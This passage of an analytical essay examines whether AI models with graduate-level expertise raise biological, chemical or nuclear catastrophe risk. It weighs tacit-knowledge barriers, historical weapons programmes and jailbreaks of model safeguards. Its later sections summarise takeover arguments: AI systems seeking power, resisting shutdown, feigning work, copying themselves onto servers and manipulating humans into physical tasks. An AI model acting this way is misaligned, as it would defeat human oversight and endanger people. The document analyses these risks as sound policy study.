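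Bostrom uses "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He thinks any large population includes some such people, because human character and circumstances vary so much. When destruction is this easy, even a tiny residual is enough to destroy civilisation.

The thought experiment assumes away every obstacle except knowledge, so a model that taught everyone physics would be dangerous in that world. It assumes that the materials are in every home, that the device works on the first attempt, and that putting it together takes no practised skill, no colleagues and so little time that the police have little chance to notice. These assumptions are false for real nuclear weapons. Universities have taught the basic physics for decades, yet only nine states have the weapons, and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. The main obstacle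 is getting the nuclear material, and a better education in physics doesn't remove it.

Bostrom's milder versions are closer to the debate about biology. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small bomb. He thinks this might not threaten civilisation, since most cities would probably survive. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team also needs a year, but it makes a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. Bostrom expects this would probably destroy civilisation within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed. A more destructive weapon can therefore threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make.

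This is probably the best support for the view, because a good tutor might make a motivated beginner roughly "semi-skilled". But Bostrom stipulates that such a team can succeed, which is the point people disagree about in the real world. His own suggestions for reducing biological risk include background checks at some laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and limiting the supply of synthetic DNA to a few monitored companies. These measures would be useless against "easy nukes", and they could help with biology only if people still need more than knowledge.

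### Ten thousand new PhDs a year

The early 2026 Transformer article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. At that rate, it trains about a quarter of a million in 25 years. Yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. If advanced expertise were enough to cause a catastrophe, it seems somebody would have caused one by now.

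The usual reply, which AI Frontiers makes about virologists, is that hardly any of these experts want to carry out an attack. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use a biological weapon. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, made the same point about terrorism in general, saying that "most people don't want to do terrorism". If one person in ten million has the motive, the expected number among a quarter of a million PhDs is 0.025, so the PhDs' record is very weak evidence about what a motivated expert could do.

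A few trained people have tried, though. Seiichi Endo studied virology at graduate level before joining Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas in 1995. He ran its biological weapons programme, which had money and several years but failed to produce a weapon capable of mass killing. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax letters. Their cases show that some people with a motive do complete the training. They also suggest that graduate-level knowledge was not sufficient at the time, and Amodei accepts this when he writes that Endo lacked the expertise and resources to succeed. Amodei and Esvelt both argue that biotechnology has since become much more accessible, so someone like Endo would have a better chance today. That is plausible, but evidence from the 1990s can't confirm it. Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological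 attacks in all of history, too few to show whether a lack of knowledge stopped other people from attacking.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that most violent people without training might not choose a biological attack, even if a model made one possible. A contagious agent could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies that many killers have. The work would also take months, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience. If so, the time required would still deter most of them, even if a model removed the need for a long education.

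Amodei answers that this is "very flimsy protection". Ideological terrorists can be patient, as the 9/11 hijackers were, and even if few people have the motive, one of them has to succeed only once. Fashions in violence also change. He notes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings later became more common, apparently because killers copied one another and not because of new technology. A first biological attack might therefore make the method more attractive to others. Even so, he would bet against an attack happening as soon as the means become widely available. He is concerned about the total risk across millions of people over a few years.

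There is now some evidence that people with worrying aims ask models for help. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, mentions five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September, in which users hid their countries while asking for help to enhance pathogens or toxins. However, some of the requests seem to have come from state laboratories, according to a *New York Times* analysis reported by Enikos, a Greek news site. Unlike the untrained loner in Amodei's argument, state scientists already have an education and a laboratory. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were also more worried about sophisticated actors than novices. With a model's help, a disgruntled virologist is more likely to succeed than a novice, but needs less graduate-level knowledge from it.

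### A library and a tutor

Nearly all graduate-level knowledge is already in libraries or online. Sceptics argued in 2023 that chatbots therefore offered nothing that a search engine didn't. SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible information is based on a similar idea.

However, people who can find a fact can't always use it. AI Frontiers points out that most people outside virology cannot understand the field's literature. GPQA is also some evidence of this, since web access helped skilled people from other fields so little. A model can find the relevant facts, explain them at the user's level and identify which ones matter. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that there is a "stark qualitative difference" between getting such a synthesis and probably failing to find the pieces oneself.

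Amodei denies that all the necessary information was ever on Google, and he writes that his concern is "not merely fixed or static knowledge". He compares the danger to technical support, in which an expert stays on the line while a customer tries something, reports what went wrong and tries again. A model could guide someone of average ability in this way for weeks or months. He reports that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. How much this matters depends on the starting likelihood, since tripling a one-in-ten-thousand chance would still leave success very unlikely. A later section covers the trials with novices.

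This is a good answer to the library objection, but it changes what a threshold should measure. Besides graduate-level knowledge, a patient tutor needs the ability to diagnose mistakes, notice what a beginner has misunderstood and keep a long project on course. GPQA doesn't test these skills. Amodei also often has in mind a much stronger system, a "genius" who is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. His essay therefore supports a threshold for interactive help more than one for knowledge alone.

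Demonstrations by experts don't close this gap. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) describes how Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, took a dozen sealed test tubes to a 2023 briefing for White House officials. The tubes contained ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic "if properly assembled", and he said a chatbot had supplied the recipe. RAND presents the episode as a sign of how quickly barriers have fallen. But Casagrande could judge the chatbot's answers because he was already an expert. His demonstration was much weaker evidence of what a beginner could do, especially since nobody had assembled the ingredients.

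### If the model refuses

A capability threshold should depend on what a model could help a malicious user do if its safeguards failed. Models refuse many requests for help with weapons, but refusal is one of the safeguards that the threshold exists to require, so a developer can't use it to show that the threshold is unnecessary.

Amodei writes that users can jailbreak any model, so Anthropic uses classifiers as a second line of defence. In some models, they account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users. He says they are meant to stop extended coaching through obscure steps, and that a user who extracts a single fact hasn't defeated them. Some other companies have classifiers too, but Amodei notes that nothing obliges a company to keep them and that each could save money by removing them, a temptation that a binding threshold would take away.

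The problem with a graduate-level threshold is that every leading model would cross it, along with many that have never caused concern. The safeguards can be narrower than the threshold, so that they don't get in the way of millions of students and researchers. AI Frontiers proposes filters that by default block detailed instructions for manipulating certain dangerous pathogens, with exemptions for researchers whose work the company has checked. Manheim would leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of the training data. He accepts that this would make models less useful for some research, but thinks it would make them "very hard to misuse". Either proposal would make little difference to a chemistry or physics student.

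### Catastrophe or extinction

Bostrom sets his standard below human extinction. He counts civilisation as devastated if an event is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade. He mentions a separate version of his hypothesis for existential catastrophes, but deliberately chooses the lower bar because a smaller disaster would be enough to justify drastic prevention.

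Esvelt's worst cases are also extremely bad, but most fall short of extinction. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he talked about pathogens that could kill billions and set civilisation back by at least a century. He distinguished people who want to kill everyone from people who want to bring down civilisation. Neither Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, nor the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo would have wanted a weapon that left no survivors. Kaczynski hated industrial society and thought humans would be better off without it. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders expected most people to die, but wanted the enlightened to survive and build a better world.

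A century-long setback would be existential only if humanity never recovered or if the collapse led to something worse. Either is possible, but showing that either is likely would require an argument about recovery, which the five premises don't include.

Giving more people ordinary expertise leads to more attempts, which raises the chance that somebody will carry out the worst attack such expertise allows, but it doesn't make that attack any worse. With "easy nukes", hundreds of separate attacks could together end civilisation, but they probably wouldn't kill everyone.

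Amodei's essay makes the same distinction. For attacks that current models might soon make possible, he expects casualties "potentially in the millions or more". His example of a threat to all life is mirror life, which means organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Existing organisms might be unable to digest or break down mirror life. A group of scientists warned in 2024 that mirror bacteria could plausibly be created within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks an AI model might make this happen sooner, but only one "far more capable than any we have today".

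## The view that execution is the barrier

The argument that widely taught expertise is enough works only if a model with an expert's knowledge lets people skip the expert's training. Scholars who study weapons programmes doubt this. They think training mostly gives scientists practical skill that nobody has fully written down, so an attacker with excellent instructions would usually still fail in the lab or at a later stage.

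Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, has developed this case over many years. She and Kathleen Vogel, who studies how scientists work, interviewed former members of the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that since the 1980s people have predicted that each new technology, including DNA synthesis and gene editing, would let untrained people make biological weapons. She argues that past programmes mostly had the technology they needed but struggled because they lacked skill, couldn't fit the stages of the work together, or had to adapt methods to a new site.

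### How laboratory skill spreads

The philosopher Michael Polanyi summarized tacit knowledge as "we can know more than we can tell". Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) describe three kinds in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, using a classification that James Revill and Catherine Jefferson took from the sociologist Harry Collins. Weak tacit knowledge is what somebody could write down but hasn't. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, like balancing on a bicycle, that can be learned only by practice. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group of specialists who have worked together, and no single member has all of it.

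A model could plausibly supply much of the weak kind of tacit knowledge, because a trick that someone can put into words can also be posted online. Bodily skill is harder to put into words. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing many times under supervision. Even measuring out a small amount of liquid can take a student more than 50 attempts. Jefferson and colleagues report that amateur biologists in Manchester had similar difficulty, and that the more experienced among them had needed weeks to learn the technique.

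Needing a few weeks of practice would not stop a determined attacker, though. A reader of Olvera's essay who had worked with DNA thought she exaggerated slightly, since most such tasks need only ordinary coordination and first-year chemistry. Harder steps are better evidence that execution is the barrier. In 2002 researchers in New York made poliovirus from a published genetic sequence and DNA ordered by mail, and many security experts feared that terrorists could follow their paper as a recipe. Vogel interviewed the researchers and found that their success had depended on one preparation step that required craft skill. The published protocols did not show how difficult that step was.

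Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes what happened next in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. A Belgian laboratory sent a young researcher to New York specifically to learn this step. After about a year he could do it, but when he went home he couldn't. His colleagues suspected the water was different. The New York group sometimes failed too, and tried to keep its suppliers and ingredients the same because it didn't always know which differences mattered.

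This is why a protocol can work in one laboratory and fail in another. It lists the steps but leaves out local conditions that the researchers who developed it no longer notice, so a new laboratory has to experiment until it has a version that works there.

In another of her examples, from physics, Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire quality so high that Western scientists suspected them of inventing the numbers. After the Cold War, a Russian scientist showed a British laboratory how he did it. He hung the sapphire from a thread greased with oil from his own skin instead of animal grease. The laboratory then needed about a year to match his results. A chatbot could describe the thread technique, but it couldn't replace the year of practice.

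Collective knowledge is harder still to pass on, because it depends on who works with whom. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they wouldn't sell their skills abroad. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley initially agreed with this policy, but later concluded that at some institutes it had kept dangerous teams together and preserved an ability that would have faded if the members had separated.

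None of these scholars can say how high the barrier is. Vogel's *Bioweapons proliferation* warns that existing ideas about tacit knowledge are not good enough for assessing threats or designing specific policies. The barrier is also not fixed. In *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, Revill and Jefferson (2014) argue that threat assessments neglect tacit knowledge, but they also think information technology had eroded parts of the barrier years before chatbots.

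### Soviet factories

The Soviet programme had money, trained staff, samples and the protection of a state. One of its Russian institutes designed an anthrax weapon and sent a sample and about 400 pages of documentation to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. The plant's staff failed for two years, until the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the site then took three more years, and the final weapon differed from the original.

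Vector, a virology institute that the programme created in the 1970s, recruited leading specialists. Weapons scientists from another institute trained them, but the specialists still needed about five years to learn the work. American veterans told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that their programme, which had no such teachers, took about two decades to learn enough about its agents.

The staff at Stepnogorsk had far more than graduate-level knowledge, and they had the materials, but they lacked contact with the people who had done the work before. This is strong evidence that even very good instructions are not enough. But the plant had to produce a weapon in quantity for an army, and an attacker with a contagious agent might need to do much less. The Soviet cases also show only a delay, since people who kept trying eventually made the weapons work.

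The evidence comes largely from the memories of participants, who might overrate their own skill, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews suggest the opposite bias. She asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he told her it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the stages one by one, at each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and he finally admitted that it wasn't so simple.

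### Aum Shinrikyo's two weapons programmes

The cult Aum Shinrikyo is a better guide to what a private group can do. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a study that reconstructed the cult's weapons work with the help of insiders, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons.

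The cult's biological programme failed at nearly every stage. Bleek thinks the cult probably never obtained a dangerous strain of either of the two agents it seriously pursued. Its cultures became contaminated, and its spraying equipment worked badly. One member fell into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness afterwards. Bleek calls the failure "over determined", meaning that if the cult had solved any one of these problems, others would still have stopped it.

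The same cult succeeded with chemistry, making the nerve agent sarin and killing people with it in 1994 and 1995. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said at the study's launch that an appropriately trained person making chemical weapons can "follow the recipe", whereas growing bacteria requires a "hands-on feel". Endo, the virologist in charge of the cult's biological work, had little experience with bacteria.

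The money, leadership and motive were the same in both programmes, so the comparison suggests that tacit knowledge protects against biological weapons much better than against chemical ones. The cult also found the equipment and materials for sarin on the open market. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds cover both kinds of weapon, but the execution argument may be less convincing for chemistry than for biology.

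The way the cult was run also contributed a lot to the failures. Leaders exaggerated their progress to please its founder, Shoko Asahara. They sprayed one product around Tokyo even though it hadn't harmed the mice they tested it on. After police arrested three leaders over a land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, although the police didn't know about them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes from such cases that even the threat of an inspection can set a programme back. She would rather governments strengthen inspections and export controls than start by regulating each new technology.

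Bleek is less reassured. He thinks the cult's incompetence explains its failure as much as the difficulty of biology does, and that a later group might be more competent. The cult also made repeated mistakes before its sarin attacks, so a group's early failures are a poor reason to stop worrying about it.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began an experiment to find out how easily another country could design a bomb. It asked physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design one from public sources. Three took part, with two working at any one time. When they wanted to run a test, they described it on paper and the laboratory's specialists told them what the result would have been. In 1967, after less than three years, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible.

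Graduate-level physics and a good library had therefore been enough to design a nuclear weapon, more than half a century before chatbots. This is the strongest historical evidence against the idea that knowledge always needs an apprenticeship. But the physicists never had to build anything, so the experiment didn't show whether they could have obtained the nuclear material or organised the engineering. They also didn't have to do the practical work of testing, because specialists answered their questions.

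Libya's nuclear programme shows how little use a design is by itself. Libya obtained a nuclear bomb design and uranium enrichment equipment through a Pakistani smuggling network. Inspectors later found some of the equipment still in its crates, because the Libyans had nobody who could use it. Experts have trouble with other people's designs too. When the spy Klaus Fuchs gave American bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, its physicists, who already had a strong programme, still redid much of the work to check them.

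*Propaganda or Science*, a forum post about open-source AI and bioterrorism, argues that governments don't need to censor physics textbooks to prevent people from building nuclear bombs, because they can control refined uranium.

Biology has no single material as hard to get as fissile material. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a nuclear programme faces two barriers, material and skill, but most of what a biological programme needs has civilian uses and is commercially available. She thinks the remaining barrier, skill, is especially high in biology because living organisms are unpredictable and sensitive to their surroundings. Experience with one agent helps little with another. A biological version of the Nth Country Experiment would prove less, because specialists could not reliably predict on paper how an organism would behave.

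If skill is the main barrier in biology, a technology that weakened that barrier would be more dangerous there than in the nuclear field, where the shortage of material would still protect people. Partial controls in biology, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, would help, but they would protect people much less than a shortage of plutonium does.

### Whether a beginner can judge the advice

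Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a user without basic skill can't tell whether a model's advice is right, even if the model writes instructions for beginners and offers to help when something goes wrong. She points to experiments in which AI-generated protocols contained critical errors that a non-expert would have missed. Experts can spot more of the errors, but even they would have to test the advice in a laboratory. New tools can also create new problems, and it takes experience to know whether the tool or the user is at fault.

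This objection has weakened as models have improved. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that leading models were already better than experienced laboratory workers at finding errors in written biological protocols. A user can also ask a second model to check the first one's advice, or try the advice and see whether it works.

Trial and error helps less in biology than in most crafts, because a failed experiment may look the same whether the cause was a bad instruction, poor technique or an unsuitable ingredient. A remote adviser then depends on what the beginner reports, and a beginner may not notice that cells look unhealthy. Even an experienced biologist who says that cells "look happy" may be unable to explain what that means.

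Cameras could help users judge whether their cells look healthy. When her interviewer suggested a tool for this, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that a machine could capture that kind of judgement.

Her doubt is a prediction about technology, and AI has improved quickly at judging images. Olvera already expects models to give feedback on laboratory work from live video.

### Brent and McKelvey's reply

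The most direct challenge to the execution view comes from RAND. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security by relying too much on the assumption that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. They want evaluators to stop making that assumption.

The paper first argues that if tacit knowledge is what people can't easily put into words, it stops being tacit once somebody does. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog review of the paper, it then divides tacit knowledge into separate capabilities, called "elements of success", and asks whether a model could give guidance on each. These elements include obtaining materials and carrying out procedures, and evaluators could test them one by one.

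Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who bombed Oslo in 2011. He had no formal scientific training, but he learned from the internet how to make explosives and built a working bomb alone. His notes show that he went beyond following instructions by choosing between alternatives, dealing with practical constraints and solving unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey claim that this work was easily more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses. If he could teach himself, they see no reason why a motivated person with a model's help couldn't learn the biology.

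Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged that the models gave accurate guidance. They recommend better benchmarks, but conceded in an earlier version of the paper from June 2025 that it might already be too late for these to make much difference.

The Breivik case has several weaknesses as evidence about biology. Making explosives is chemistry, and Aum Shinrikyo's record suggests that success in chemistry doesn't carry over to biology. A procedure can also be complicated without requiring much hands-on skill. Breivik advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained the bacterium he wrote about or could have produced it. He is also a single case, chosen because he succeeded. Estimating how often self-taught attackers succeed would require counting those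 who gave up or failed, and most of them never become known.

Breivik's case counts against one part of the paper's conclusion. He had no chatbot, so if his case shows that a determined person can learn everything from the internet, a model adds less for people like him. A model could still matter for less patient people, but we can't tell how much from his example.

A different problem with the poliovirus test is that nobody did the experiment. Brent and McKelvey showed that a model can describe the work accurately, but Vogel's study of the same virus suggests that an accurate description may leave out what makes the work succeed. Techniques have changed since 2002, so her findings may overstate the difficulty today. Only a trial in which beginners do the lab work could settle whether a description is enough, and a later section covers such trials. Producing a live virus is also not enough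 to make a weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that the American and Soviet programmes both had agents that failed at later stages.

She doesn't name Brent and McKelvey in her article, but she responds to their definition of tacit knowledge. In her view, it covers only the part that people can put into words, and leaves out what scientists do without being aware of it, what only a team knows, and the habits of an organisation that help its members learn.

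Developers' tests, such as TroubleshootingBench, have the same limitation. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), all the models tested scored above 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, though none scored above the 80% that experts reached by consensus. This shows that models can answer many questions about things people usually learn at the bench, but the test covers only what an expert was able to write down.

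Brent and McKelvey are right that calling knowledge "tacit" shouldn't end the discussion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that models can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. But Brent and McKelvey don't establish that a lack of these kinds is what stops attackers.

### If the adviser is always available

Nobody in these historical cases had an adviser who knew every relevant field, never got tired and answered within seconds. The more of the failures such an adviser would have prevented, the less reliable these cases are as a guide to the risk from AI.

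Competent scientific advice might have prevented some of Aum Shinrikyo's failures. Endo was working outside his speciality, and an adviser could have told him early on that his products were probably harmless. But the cult's leaders had already ignored the results of tests on mice, so they might have ignored an adviser too.

An AI adviser might help more with the problems of secrecy. In the Hear This Idea interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains that secret programmes divide up the work, so people who could solve each other's problems may never meet. They also prefer loyal staff to able ones. South Africa's programme, for example, put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities. Someone with a good model could consult it about many fields without recruiting anyone, so fewer people could inform on the programme. This would remove part of the organisational barrier, though the model's developer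 might notice the conversations.

Stepnogorsk is harder to interpret because, although the plant needed its visitors, it's unknown whether daily advice by telephone would have worked as well. The Belgian researcher's experience suggests that advice has limits. He had a year of personal teaching, far more than a chatbot can offer, and still failed in his own laboratory.

Terrorists also need time for trial and error, which brings its own risks, according to the Aum study as quoted by Fox News. If a model cut the number of failed attempts, the police would have less time to notice. It might also keep beginners from giving up. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says scientists persist through repeated failure when they have seen somebody else succeed. Reading in a model's output that a result is possible may be a weak substitute for seeing someone achieve it.

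History is therefore better evidence about practical skill and organisation than about advice. Recent experiments have started to provide evidence about advice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that models often brought novices up to expert level, but only on tasks done at a computer. Automated laboratories might eventually do some of the manual work too, and even the most sceptical specialists Olvera interviewed thought this possible.

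On the execution view, a threshold should depend on what people can accomplish with a model, and CB-1 and High are already worded that way. A high score on a knowledge test would be a reason to run practical trials, but not proof of danger.

The view is least reassuring about attackers who already have the skill. Brent and McKelvey criticize benchmarks for overlooking how much a model could help such people, and this criticism holds even if they are wrong about beginners. A disgruntled virologist might lack knowledge rather than skill, though probably not the kind of knowledge that a graduate course teaches.

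## The view that agency and physical means make the difference

In the arguments so far, people carry out the attack, and an AI model teaches or advises them. Some writers worry more about an AI system that could act without them. In their view, ordinary expertise becomes a threat to humanity's survival once a system can use it to pursue goals over a long period and has some way of acting on the world. Even if its expertise went no further than what a good university teaches, the system would be dangerous because it could keep working at a plan, change it when people resisted, and run as a very large number of copies.

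### An accident and an adversary

A careful statement of the view comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He focuses on systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political strategy or persuasion.
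- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. The system could work out, for instance, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

GPQA has some bearing on the first property and almost none on the others. Even for the first, matching PhDs isn't enough, because Carlsmith compares the system with the best humans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's top Go players, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game. A language model that writes a good business plan on request doesn't count as a planner unless it chooses its output to promote some objective.

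Having a body is not one of the three properties. Carlsmith allows that a system that can only answer questions may still be an agent, so a system could have agency without being able to act physically. One branch of OpenAI's Critical level for biology requires both agency and the ability to act physically.

Carlsmith thinks agency matters because a system that plans can resist efforts to contain the harm it causes. A nuclear meltdown does great damage, but the contamination isn't trying to spread. A planner with a bad objective has a reason to acquire money, computing power and influence, since these help with nearly any objective, and to stop people from switching it off. Without power-seeking of this kind, he finds it much harder to see why humans would fail to notice and correct a problem before it became existential.

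This is a good reason to connect agency with existential risk in particular. A terrorist with a model's help might kill thousands of people, but the survivors could investigate, develop treatments and make arrests. However, Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that pathogens are a closer analogy than contamination, because they copy themselves, and a sufficiently lethal one might do permanent harm with no agent directing it. Agency is therefore probably not necessary for extinction, but it weakens people's ability to correct their mistakes, which protects them against most other dangers.

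In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%. He based the estimate on probabilities he assigned to six premises. The first, that someone could build such systems at an affordable cost by then, got 65%. He calls the result "highly-unstable". He also writes that he has not heard of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for the risk, and he doubts that one exists.

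### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

Carlsmith's first property requires superhuman ability at something. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, thinks human-level ability would be enough if there were a great deal of it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he assumes that AI systems are all willing to attack humanity for "some weird reason" and can coordinate. He then asks whether they would win, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

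Karnofsky starts with a single system that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Adapting figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training takes about 10³⁰ calculations and that running the system takes 10¹⁴ per second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years. The company that trained the system could therefore use the same computers to run some 300 million copies for a year. That number is equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces.

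The copies could then earn money, rent more computers, and research ways to run more copies on the same hardware. Their number might soon reach billions. Karnofsky thinks that if a population about as large as humanity, with similar skills and its own resources, wanted to disempower humanity, "we've got a civilization-level problem".

The estimate of 300 million copies is only as reliable as the assumed ratio between the computing power available and the computing power each copy needs. If each copy needed ten times as much, there would be about 30 million. The copies would also have learned the same things in the same way, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. This would make 300 million copies less useful than 300 million different scientists.

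The execution view also suggests a difficulty with Karnofsky's feedback loop. A large population of virtual scientists could write software or trade shares almost without limit, but biologists need laboratories, and cells take time to grow. The loop is therefore more convincing for money and computing than for weapons development, which is one of the ways he imagines the AIs overpowering humanity.

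Each copy in this argument has skills comparable to those of a highly paid professional, such as a scientist or software engineer, so something like graduate-level knowledge is one requirement. But a model with that knowledge that can't work alone for long would not produce such a population, however many copies a company ran.

### Software, people and machines

Karnofsky thinks we should worry about AIs even though they have no bodies. He compares them to a huge and rapidly growing number of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, and who he thinks should worry us too. The analogy makes it hard to dismiss the danger merely because AIs lack bodies, but it doesn't explain how AIs would act without them. His examples suggest three routes.

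Software gives an AI system its most direct way to act. The system can trade, write programs and rent servers, and it may be able to get into badly protected computers, without waiting for a person. However, through software it can only affect things connected to a network.

An AI system could get people to do the rest by paying them, deceiving them, threatening them or making them genuine promises. They would provide physical labor and a legal identity, so that property the system used would officially belong to a human. A hired specialist might also provide practical skill, so human help does more than software to answer the execution argument. But it has the weaknesses of other secret projects, including the risk that a helper tells the police.

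Persuasion may be less of an obstacle than it once seemed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They pointed out that participants in existing tests had little or nothing to lose, such as a £20 bonus. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Giving to charity is very different from helping with a crime, though an AI system that pays people for work that looks harmless doesn't have to persuade them to act against their interests.

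Machines such as drones, factory robots and automated laboratories (which a later section covers) would let a system act physically without human help. Karnofsky expects people to put AI in charge of many of them because doing so is profitable. This route matters most for extinction. Computers need electricity, repairs and spare parts, which people now provide, so a system that killed everyone would soon stop running unless machines could do that work. A system with a strategy would presumably wait until machines could, though one that didn't aim to survive might not.

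Karnofsky also considers whether people could unplug the servers. He replies that a coordinated population of AIs would look for places safe from shutdown, for instance by getting human allies to rent property, or by pretending to still do their jobs for the company that ran them. Restricting AI to a few computers might not help either, because a single system that got loose could copy itself onto all the unused ones. He calls this part of the argument "necessarily speculative", and it is closer to a list of possibilities than to a causal account. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds the same problem in the wider debate, which it criticises for offering few concrete, step-by-step descriptions of how AI could get from its present abilities to a catastrophic threat.

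### The least capable system that could do it

Karnofsky's copies are good at almost everything. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Kaj Sotala asks whether a much narrower system would be enough. He calls the abilities that could do major damage "crucial capabilities" and discusses social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. An AI system that was excellent at one of these and poor at everything else could still be dangerous.

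How capable an AI would have to be to pose a major risk depends on the world around it. For example, the skill needed to pose a major risk through biological attack depends on the strength of the world's biological defences. In some circumstances human intelligence is already enough, since whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. If Sotala is right, no fixed score on a science test can mark the start of the danger. Better vaccines or stricter control of materials would raise the ability an attacker needs, and giving AI systems control of weapons would lower it.

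Sotala also doubts that an AI system would have to escape. Its owners might free it because competitors were freeing theirs, because they trusted it, or because they were desperate. It might also have control without anyone deciding to hand it over. He imagines a system that officially only advises a company, but whose advice has never been wrong, so no employee wants to risk their job by ignoring it. Such a system would act through employees without bribing or deceiving them.

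He distinguishes two outcomes that people often confuse. A decisive strategic advantage would let an AI system dominate the world completely, while a major strategic advantage would only let it cause a catastrophe, which he defines as serious damage on a global scale with at least ten million deaths. Several rival AI systems might each act early, despite poor chances of success, because waiting would let another get ahead. They could do terrible damage before people contained them. This damage would not itself be an existential catastrophe, but he thinks it could disrupt institutions so badly that the next failure would be worse.

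The forum post *Minimum Viable Exterminator* tries to describe the least capable system that could kill everyone. The system must be able to design a method, carry it out in the real world, and keep extermination as a lasting goal. The post dates from the time of AutoGPT, an early program that had a language model work through a task step by step. In its example, a similar program uses a specialised scientific model for the design and persuades people over the internet to do the physical work.

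The post acknowledges weaknesses in the idea. It assumes that a small team of human experts could in theory do the same thing, and it puts any one such system's chance of success "well below" 1%. But it argues that people will run a great many of these systems, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds, just as someone who rolls a billion-sided die a hundred million times has about a 10% chance of getting a particular number at least once.

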